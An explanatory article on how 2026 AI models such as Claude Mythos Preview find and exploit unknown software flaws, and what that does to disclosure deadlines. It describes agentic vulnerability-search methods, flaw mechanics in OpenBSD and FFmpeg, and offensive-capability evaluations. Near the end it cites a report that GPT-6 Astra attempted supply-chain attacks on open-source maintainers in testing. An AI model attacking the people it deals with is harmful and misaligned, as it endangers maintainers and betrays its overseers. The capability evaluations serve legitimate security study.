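# AI models that find unknown software flaws: the 2026 jump in capability and what it does to vulnerability disclosure

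## What is a zero-day, and how does coordinated disclosure work?

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do things its owner did not allow, such as reading another person's messages or running their own programs. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the number of days they have had to work on one. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability, and a zero-day attack uses a vulnerability before a fix is released. The usual practice for someone who finds a zero-day is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details.

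That practice developed when few people had the skill to find a serious flaw. In 2026, general-purpose AI models, the kind that answer questions and write code, became able to find large numbers of unknown flaws, including some in code that experts had reviewed for decades. How much of the practice can survive depends on its purpose and assumptions.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher is testing an open-source library (free code that other programs can use) that opens image files. Its two maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, are unpaid volunteers. A phone maker has built the library into its photo app. The researcher notices that the library doesn't check the width stated at the top of an image file before using it, so a false width makes the library write data past the end of the memory it has set aside. She makes an image that uses this flaw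 to crash the photo app. The image is a proof of concept, an exploit that only shows the flaw can be exploited. An attacker would need to do much more work to take control of the phone.

She now has to report it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) lists the usual routes as reporting directly to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software), through a bug bounty program, or through a coordinator. A bug bounty is a payment that a company offers outsiders for valid reports. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports on and settles disputes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest coordinators, has done this work since 1988, according to its own manual, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

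Many organizations still give outsiders no clear way to report a flaw, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, an account of 2026 advice from two US security agencies. The agencies want companies to promise a "safe harbor", meaning that they will not use hacking laws against researchers who act in good faith.

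Say the report reaches the volunteers on day 0. They begin with triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. Many reports fail at this stage. Some are too vague to reproduce, and others describe a flaw the project already knows about, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The standard measure of seriousness is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to do something first, and how much damage follows. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or more are critical. The image flaw would probably be rated high.

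In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, points out that a severity score does not measure how likely an attacker is to find a flaw. A vendor that delays fixing a low-scoring flaw accepts a smaller harm, but attackers can still find it as easily as before.

The volunteers write a fix, or patch, and the researcher checks it, because vendors' initial patches are sometimes incomplete or introduce a new flaw (Project Zero, 2019). Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. An agreement to do so until a set date is called an embargo. Telling the phone maker early would let it prepare, but each extra party makes a leak more likely. By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include.

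On day 25 the volunteers release a new version. They also obtain a CVE record, a public entry that gives the disclosed vulnerability a standard number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many large vendors are authorities for their own products. A CERT/CC diagram of the process shows that the record then passes into the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government runs.

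The phone remains vulnerable until its maker takes the new version, tests it with the photo app and sends out an update, and the owner installs it. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation by a given user. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, distinguishes an earlier period, the "upstream patch gap", when the library has a fix but the phone maker has not yet picked it up. These delays vary widely. A cloud service can often fix its own servers quickly and protect most customers at once, while CERT/CC warns that some household and industrial devices need new firmware or even physical replacement.

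Finally, the researcher publishes her technical account. Administrators can use it to judge how urgent the update is, and other developers can check their own code for the same mistake. Attackers read it too, so people have argued for decades about when to publish it.

### Publish at once, or leave it to the vendor?

One camp favored full disclosure, which meant publishing everything as early as possible. They argued that users cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have never heard of, that attackers may already know of it, and that public embarrassment gets flaws fixed. The other camp wanted the vendor to choose the date, arguing that details published before a fix mostly help attackers. CERT/CC partly agrees with the second camp, saying that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers an advantage until there is one.

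For over a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to disclose flaws, and they were dissatisfied with the results. Vendors took more than six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some. They had little reason to hurry because, while a flaw stays secret, delay does the vendor almost no harm and the users at risk don't know about it.

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a date to work to and limits how long users go uninformed. The finder sets a number of days after the private report and, by default, publishes the flaw when they run out, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC used such deadlines before Google did. Hernan's *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000) announced that from October 9 of that year, CERT/CC would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the initial report, patched or not, with earlier or later dates possible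 in unusual cases. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline.

No theory gives the right length for a disclosure deadline. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* says that whether 45 days is long enough, or 217 unreasonable, depends mostly on how complicated the flaw is and how many companies must act. Google (2015) defended its 90-day deadline as "middle-of-the-road", comparing it with 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, another coordinator. So 90 days began as a judgment about what vendors could manage.

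Chinese law limits how finders can disclose flaws. Since September 2021, it has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. It has also forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix is available or to share them with overseas organizations other than the vendor.

### Project Zero's rule, 2014 to 2025

Evans (2014) promised in *Announcing Project Zero* that the team would report flaws only to the vendor and record them in a database that would later become public. In its early work, the team adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline and became involved in a public dispute. According to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, Google in one case refused to withhold details of a Microsoft flaw for what was reportedly two more days, until the patch was due.

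In February 2015 Google relaxed its disclosure deadlines. A vendor that committed to releasing a patch within 14 days after the deadline would get those extra days, and no deadline would fall on a weekend or a US public holiday. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, thought the changes were reasonable and preserved the main message that vendors must patch quickly or someone will exploit the flaw.

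Under the rule, Project Zero published details after 90 days or when the vendor fixed the flaw, whichever came first, so a fast fix also meant earlier publication, perhaps before many users had installed the patch. Willis (2020) announced a one-year trial of publishing after 90 days regardless of when the flaw was fixed. A vendor that finished on day 20 would then have 70 days to get the patch onto people's machines. Project Zero also hoped the change would lead to more thorough fixes. Vendors had too often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw without fixing its cause, so attackers could revive an old exploit with small changes.

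It did not work as intended. Willis (2021) found no significant change in how quickly vendors produced patches, and vendors still worried about publication before most users had updated. The replacement, "90+30", explicitly gave vendors 90 days to fix the flaw, then gave users 30 days to install the patch before the technical details were published. If a vendor missed the 90-day deadline, the details were published without the 30-day delay.

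| When the vendor releases a fix | Details published, 2015–2019 | Details published, 2020 | Details published, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | About day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Day 85 | About day 85 | Day 90 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, with the grace period agreed | Some time after the fix | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| No fix in sight | From day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Flaws already under attack had a separate deadline of seven days. Willis expected to tighten the main rule to 84 and 28 days in 2022, both divisible by seven so that a deadline would rarely land on a weekend. But the 90+30 rule stood until November 2026, when Project Zero announced a schedule of shorter deadlines.

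By Project Zero's own figures, the deadlines worked. Around 2014, some fixes took more than six months. By July 2025, the team had 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch available to users. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

Some of the numbers make the results look better than they were, though. In February 2015 Google reported that vendors had fixed 95% of recent flaws on time, but it counted only flaws filed since October 1, 2014 that already had a fix. The count therefore left out slower cases, since no fix in it could have taken longer than about 135 days. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. The record is therefore good evidence that Google's deadlines make vendors fix the flaws it reports faster, but weaker evidence that software flaws in general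 were fixed sooner.

The team rarely extended the deadline. By mid-2025 it had done so for ten reports from five episodes. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that stayed undisclosed for 216 days.

The last change before 2026 addressed the upstream patch gap. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of making it. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw. In the invented case, the phone maker would learn in the first week that its image library had a flaw and could prepare to ship an update. Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, adopted the same trial for its reports.

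CERT/CC gives the opposite advice: "Don't tease." In its experience, a skilled person can find a flaw just from knowing which feature of a product contains it. Project Zero replies that all complex software has flaws, so naming a product gives an attacker no useful information. The risk depends largely on how specific the notice is ("macOS" or one image decoder) and how much effort a reader would need to search for the flaw.

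### What the 90 days take for granted

Keeping a flaw secret for three months protects users only if few other people can find it. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who led security for the programming language Go, describes the bargain from the maintainer's side. Maintainers may ignore ordinary suggestions from strangers, but they owed security researchers a prompt answer and public credit. In return, researchers provided a hard-to-find insight and kept it confidential until the fix was ready. Both the insight and the confidentiality were valuable because they were scarce.

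Coordinated disclosure also depends on a second finder being unlikely to turn up within those months. When another party independently finds the same flaw, it is called rediscovery, or a collision. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists unlikely rediscovery among the assumptions of older policies. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a similar list from the security researcher Himanshu Anand, starting with the assumption that whoever found the bug is probably the only one who has.

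Project Zero justified having a disclosure deadline by pointing to cases where attackers had found the same flaws it had. If only the finder and the vendor could know of a flaw, nobody would need to hurry. A 90-day deadline makes sense if rediscovery is common enough to make open-ended silence dangerous but rare enough to make three months of it tolerable.

The 30 days for installation rest on a different assumption, that turning a patch into an exploit takes skill and time. A patch shows what changed in the code, which usually reveals where the mistake was. Project Zero knew that attackers studied patches and quickly worked out the details, but a working attack needed more than that. The team's reports typically covered one flaw in a chain of several, and it argued that anyone able to build the rest of the chain could usually have managed without the report. It used the same reasoning to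 defend publishing unfixed flaws when a deadline passed. Critics held that publication still gave vital information to many more attackers. The underlying disagreement was about how much work it takes to exploit a known flaw.

Disclosure rules also depend on the pace of reports. *The day after the zero-days* (2026), from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, observes that the usual cycle of triage and repair worked while human labor limited how fast flaws were found. Project Zero's 2,131 reports over eleven years average fewer than four a week across all the vendors it dealt with. At that rate people could discuss each flaw individually, and the rules relied on those discussions. A grace period needed a request and an answer, and agreeing that a flaw counted as fixed often took several exchanges with the vendor.

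## How does a language model find a flaw nobody knew about?

Many flaws begin with an assumption that a programmer never checked. In the image library, for example, the programmer assumed that the width stated at the top of a file was correct. A language model looks for such assumptions much as a human researcher does. It reads the code, picks out an assumption that might not always be true, and runs the program on an input that would violate it. By 2026, models could do this with almost no help, and people could run thousands of searches.

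The model looks for flaws as an agent. It writes a command, ordinary software called a harness or scaffold runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next command.

### The search loop

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of such a search. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organizations. The model works in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection that holds the program and its source code. There it can crash the program repeatedly without affecting anyone else's system. The model receives a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.

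A large project can have thousands of files, and many contain nothing an attacker could use, so the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet or checks users' identities gets a 5. The harness then assigns a separate copy of the model to each file, starting with the highest rated. Giving each copy a different file also makes it less likely that hundreds of copies will report the same bug.

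In the image library, a copy of the model might start with the code that opens a file, follow the image's width to the point where the library sets aside memory, and find no check. It would then make an image with a false width and run the library on it. If nothing went wrong, the model might have missed a check elsewhere, and it would go back to the code. It could also add lines that print the program's internal values, or use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program partway through. Each copy finishes by either reporting that it found no bug or writing a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the problem.

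Another copy of the model then reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This step removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), people at outside security firms then reproduce each finding they receive, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this outside check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for them.

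A model can find flaws quickly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory flaw in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it, and the team filed a report. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

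A model can also search software whose source code is secret. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the finished program, then look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the original program.

### Why the model has to run the program

Language models can write convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had this problem when it tried auditing risky code with older models such as GPT-4. Those models only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla says that harnesses, which let a model create and run its own tests, "completely changed this." A model that can't reproduce a suspected flaw can drop it before anyone spends time on it.

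A test is useful only if there is a reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. For memory errors, researchers often use AddressSanitizer, a tool that builds extra checks into a program. A program that writes a few bytes past the end of its memory might otherwise keep running normally, but these checks stop it and report the error and where it occurred. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's explanation is.

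Ben Asher and colleagues call a trusted check of this kind a "task verifier". They found that Claude works best when it has one, because the feedback lets it keep revising its attempts throughout the search. A fast, reliable check also makes it practical to run the same search hundreds of times, since nobody has to read all the failures.

The test cases also help the people who receive the reports. Mozilla's engineers had seen many AI-assisted bug reports that wasted their time. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that Anthropic's reports differed because they included minimal test cases, which let the security team reproduce each problem quickly.

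Carlini and colleagues say that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from invented ones. They cite the 112 bugs they reported to Mozilla from the Opus 4.6 search, all of which were real. Ben Asher and colleagues count only 22 of them as vulnerabilities. AddressSanitizer can show that a program misused its memory, but someone still has to work out whether an attacker could trigger the error and gain anything from it.

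No equivalent detector exists for logic flaws, where the code runs smoothly but does something it shouldn't. A login page that lets someone in without a password doesn't crash or misuse memory, so the model has to understand what a login page is for to recognize the flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can do this reliably, but they acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for these flaws.

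Some of the logic flaws have since become public. By November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed a complete login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat and a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that allowed forged certificates. Confirming such flaws depends more on human review. The outside firms confirmed about 94% of all the findings they reviewed, though Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will not fix.

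### What fuzzing and static analysis miss

Programmers already had two automated ways to look for flaws. The first is fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or altered input and watches for crashes. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. Fuzzing costs little to run, requires little understanding of the program, and provides an input that anyone can use to reproduce the crash.

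Fuzzing is bad at finding flaws that need several exact conditions at once. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built the *SEC-bench Pro* test tasks from known flaws, say this makes browser engines and the Linux kernel difficult targets. An input may first have to put the software into a particular internal state, with certain objects arranged in memory in a certain way, before the flaw has any effect. Random changes to an input rarely produce those conditions. Fuzzers also miss most logic flaws, because these don't cause a crash.

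Developers often measure testing by coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that the tests run. High coverage can be misleading, because a line may work for millions of values and fail for one. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that Opus 4.6 found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Finding it required understanding how GIF compression works. Tests that ran every line and branch might still have missed it.

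The second method, static analysis, scans code without running it and applies rules that people wrote in advance. A rule might flag any place where a program copies text into a fixed-size space without checking the text's length. The scan can cover code that tests rarely reach. But it misses mistakes that no rule describes, and a general rule can't capture what one project's login page is supposed to allow. Static analysis also raises many false alarms. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and software flaws, say that false positives from fuzzers and static analyzers are why triage, proof and repair remained work for human experts.

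A language model can read code with an understanding of what the code is meant to do, then test for the flaws it suspects. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how Opus 4.6 did this. The model looked at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had fixed, spotted patterns that tend to cause problems, or understood a piece of logic well enough to know which input would break it. In Ghostscript, a program for processing documents, it compared earlier fixes with similar code that lacked them. In the smart-card software OpenSC, it found an overflow by examining risky text-handling code.

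| Method | Where it looks | What it reports | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Code that its inputs happen to reach | Crashes and detected memory errors | Flaws that need several exact conditions; logic flaws |
| Static analysis | Code it can scan without running | Matches with a rule | Flaws that no rule describes; flaws that depend on what the project intended |
| Language model with tools | Files it rates as promising | Suspected flaws, with a test that reproduces them where possible | Unknown, and different from run to run |

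Nobody knows how many flaws the models miss, because there is no complete list of the flaws in real software to check against. Reviewers can check every flaw that a model does report, so Lbath and colleagues rate systems by the share of their results that are correct. When a model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

Developers still use older tools alongside the models. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 debuggers and fuzzers to use in its search, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), and Mozilla built its harness on top of its existing fuzzing system.

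### The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and people often use it for firewalls and routers. The flaw was in its handling of TCP, an internet protocol that numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can confirm which ones have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added an option that lets a receiver report gaps. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived, the sender needs to resend only bytes 11 to 14.

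The sender keeps a list of these gaps. When a new report comes in, the code deletes any gaps that have been filled, and adds one to the end of the list if the report reveals another. The code had two mistakes. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. And when it added a gap to the end of the list, it assumed that the list still had an entry to attach it to. The patch from OpenBSD (2026) shows this assumption in a comment at that spot, "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)", which means that the last entry exists.

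That assumption looked safe because it could fail only if a single report both deleted the one remaining gap and revealed a new one. The reported range would have to start before the old gap and also after the last byte confirmed so far, which seems impossible.

But TCP's byte numbers go up to about four billion and then start again at zero, so a smaller number doesn't always come before a larger one. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works if the numbers are reasonably close together, as genuine ones always are. Because the code never checked the start of the range, an attacker could supply a number so far away that it passed both tests. The system would then try to write to a list entry that no longer existed, and crash.

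A reviewer could easily excuse either mistake. The missing check was usually harmless on its own, and according to the comment, the other case could not arise. A fuzzer was unlikely to find the flaw, because it would have had to produce an extremely distant starting number at the right moment. *OpenBSD 7.9*, Plura's article for the German technology site heise, makes that point and adds that the crash has probably never happened in practice.

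OpenBSD released a fix on March 25, 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. It adds the missing check on the start of the range and confirms that the list has a last entry before using it. The flaw let an attacker repeatedly crash a machine over the network, but Carlini and colleagues report no way to take control of one. They consider it the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD, while OpenBSD labeled its patch a "reliability fix".

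The run that found the flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. That is a few hundred dollars per finding, not counting the time people spent checking the findings.

### The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw

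FFmpeg is free software for encoding and decoding video, and nearly every major video service relies on it. Researchers have fuzzed it so heavily that some have written papers on how best to fuzz software like it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format.

H.264 divides each video frame into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The decoder sometimes looks at a neighboring block to smooth the edge between the two, but only if both belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice here yet".

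The code was safe only if no real slice ever had that number. The decoder's slice counter can go above 65,535, the highest value the table's entries can hold. Ordinary video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets close. But a file deliberately built with an enormous number of slices could contain one whose number matched the marker. The decoder would then treat a block that didn't exist as a real neighbor and write outside its memory.

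The marker dates from 2003, when developers added H.264 support, but it became dangerous only after they reorganized the code in 2010. To see the problem, a reviewer of the later change would have had to know about a choice made seven years earlier. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They would keep missing it as long as their videos had a normal number of slices, because the line worked correctly on those.

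The search took several hundred runs, cost roughly $10,000, and also found other flaws in FFmpeg. This one wasn't critical. It let an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues believe it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Anthropic says FFmpeg's developers have patched it.

Both flaws went unnoticed through decades of normal use because the code handled genuine connections and videos correctly. They may not be typical of what the model finds. Carlini and colleagues picked them as particularly interesting, and had few to choose from because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the model's findings by then.

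The low cost per run may matter as much as the model's insight. Experts have limited time and tend to skip code they assume someone else has checked. Carlini and colleagues argue that models make it possible to search nearly every important file, including those experts would skip. They cite another flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, that was relatively simple but went unnoticed for 17 years.

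### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

AI systems were finding unknown flaws before 2026. In 2024, models mostly carried out single steps in processes that people had designed, such as writing the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests. Google's Big Sleep was one of the first agents to plan a whole search, and it reported unknown flaws in real software that year, according to Lbath and colleagues. It has also helped find critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database. By October 2026, developers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws it had reported. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, for which the organizers planted flaws in open-source projects. By 2025, systems from the contest were among those finding and patching flaws in open-source software. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025, agents could find, prove and patch real flaws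 without human help. They say agents reached expert-level accuracy in May 2026, with Mythos Preview, on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years.

### Why general skill was enough

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, according to Carlini and colleagues. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. This is plausible because most of the search loop is ordinary programming. Someone fixing a routine bug also reads unfamiliar code, works out the assumptions behind it, writes a test, studies the crash and tries again. Security work also involves considering what input an attacker might send, and it draws on knowledge of past flaws, which is plentiful in public patches and advisories.

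Modest gains in general skill can make a large difference over a long task. Suppose a search takes 50 steps, and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 8% of its searches. At 99% per step, it would finish about 60%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can notice and recover from some errors. Still, they suggest how steady progress in coding could look like a sudden jump in finding flaws.

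A model can find an old flaw by remembering it from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions. Ben Asher and colleagues worried that memory could also affect tests that used old Firefox flaws, so they switched to looking for new ones in the current version. A model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported, though it may still recognize a familiar type of mistake in a new place, as human researchers mostly do.

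The statement about training comes from the company that built the model, and it doesn't rule out security material in the training data. Some evidence supports the statement. Axios reports that Opus 4.6 found its flaws without specific instructions or specialized knowledge from the testers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general-purpose model, reproduced more than half of the browser and Linux flaws in Lee and colleagues' tests, but that result is inconclusive because OpenAI may have trained the model on security tasks.

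If general skill is the main cause, developers will find it hard to build a better programming assistant without also building a better flaw finder. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

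## How far did the models' ability rise in 2026?

An attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and then usually move from one machine to others across a network. Models improved at all three steps in 2026. They could already find flaws unaided in 2025, so the larger change was in what they could do with a flaw after finding it.

### The starting point

Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by how much work they leave to a person, on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. A system reaches a level only if most of its results at that level are valid. In 2024, the first agents that could plan a whole search still needed someone to set up each target or step in when they got stuck. By mid-2025, the best agents no longer needed that help. By around June, bug bounty programs had judged 72% of 886 reports from an agent called XBOW to be genuine, and in August another system reached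 97% with flaws in Android apps.

Models were also getting better at carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

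AISI compared models on this range with a budget of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A budget ten times larger improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model, so scores are comparable only when the budgets match.

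### Claude Opus 4.6 in February

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it said the model had found about 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Anthropic counted the flaws and rated their severity itself. The Firefox search is easier to check, because Mozilla's engineers handled the reports. About one in five of the Firefox bugs counted as a vulnerability, so a total depends heavily on whether it includes all bugs or only vulnerabilities. That ratio doesn't apply to the 500, though, because Anthropic presented all of them as serious flaws.

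Opus 4.6 was far worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Ben Asher and colleagues had it try to write exploits for the Firefox flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits, both of which worked only in a test version of the browser with some of its protections removed.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic designed and ran that comparison itself, but outside tests also showed a jump in ability.

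AISI started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

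The range was easy to attack in some ways, because the model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers.

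A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a rise in the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would increase the number of complete attacks from three to six out of 10.

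ExploitBench measures exploitation more finely. The model receives one of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and Edge, and tries to build an exploit. ExploitBench scores the model on 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers that run from triggering the flaw to running any command on the target. In between, the model has to escape a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw.

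Anthropic notes that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress beyond that. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional hints from people, averaged 9.90 of 16 and reached the top tier on 21 flaws. Without hints, it still averaged 9.55. Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark, whose creators then verified the results.

One of those authors, Seunghyun Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read the transcripts individually. Lee compared Mythos Preview to a "fairly competent browser / JS engine security researcher", according to gentic.news. In one case, the model made a technique work that Lee and a colleague had dismissed as too complex. The flaws were already public, though, so the model may have drawn on descriptions in its training data.

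### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some of these tests soon afterwards. AISI has 95 short tasks in four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The difference is too small to rank them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, from the same companies, passed about half. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic, sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress.

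On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview. It averaged 5.51 with hints and 4.30 without, and fully exploited two flaws, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, found the same order, with scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The two sets of results are compatible, because models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, which left little room to show differences between them. Epoch AI, a research group, says this hid much of Mythos Preview's lead until harder tests such as ExploitBench came out. Some early skeptics had also been judging an earlier version of the model. Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many security benchmarks, shows a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws with Mythos Preview.

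GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July and did best in AISI's tests that summer, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that both models nearly completed The Last Ones. Results on that range had set Mythos Preview apart from every other model three or four months earlier, but they no longer distinguished the leading models from one another.

That month the two government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). CAISI later placed GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August, only about four months behind the US frontier.

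### The strongest models of autumn 2026

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. The benchmark is therefore no longer useful for comparing the leading models. The model was also OpenAI's first to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

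Tests on real software have no maximum score. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges involving widely used programs and mobile devices. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm's paper, reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely deployed database system. Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

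AISI's newest result, published on December 1, is for Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route deliberately left for the model to find, and its security controls are stronger.

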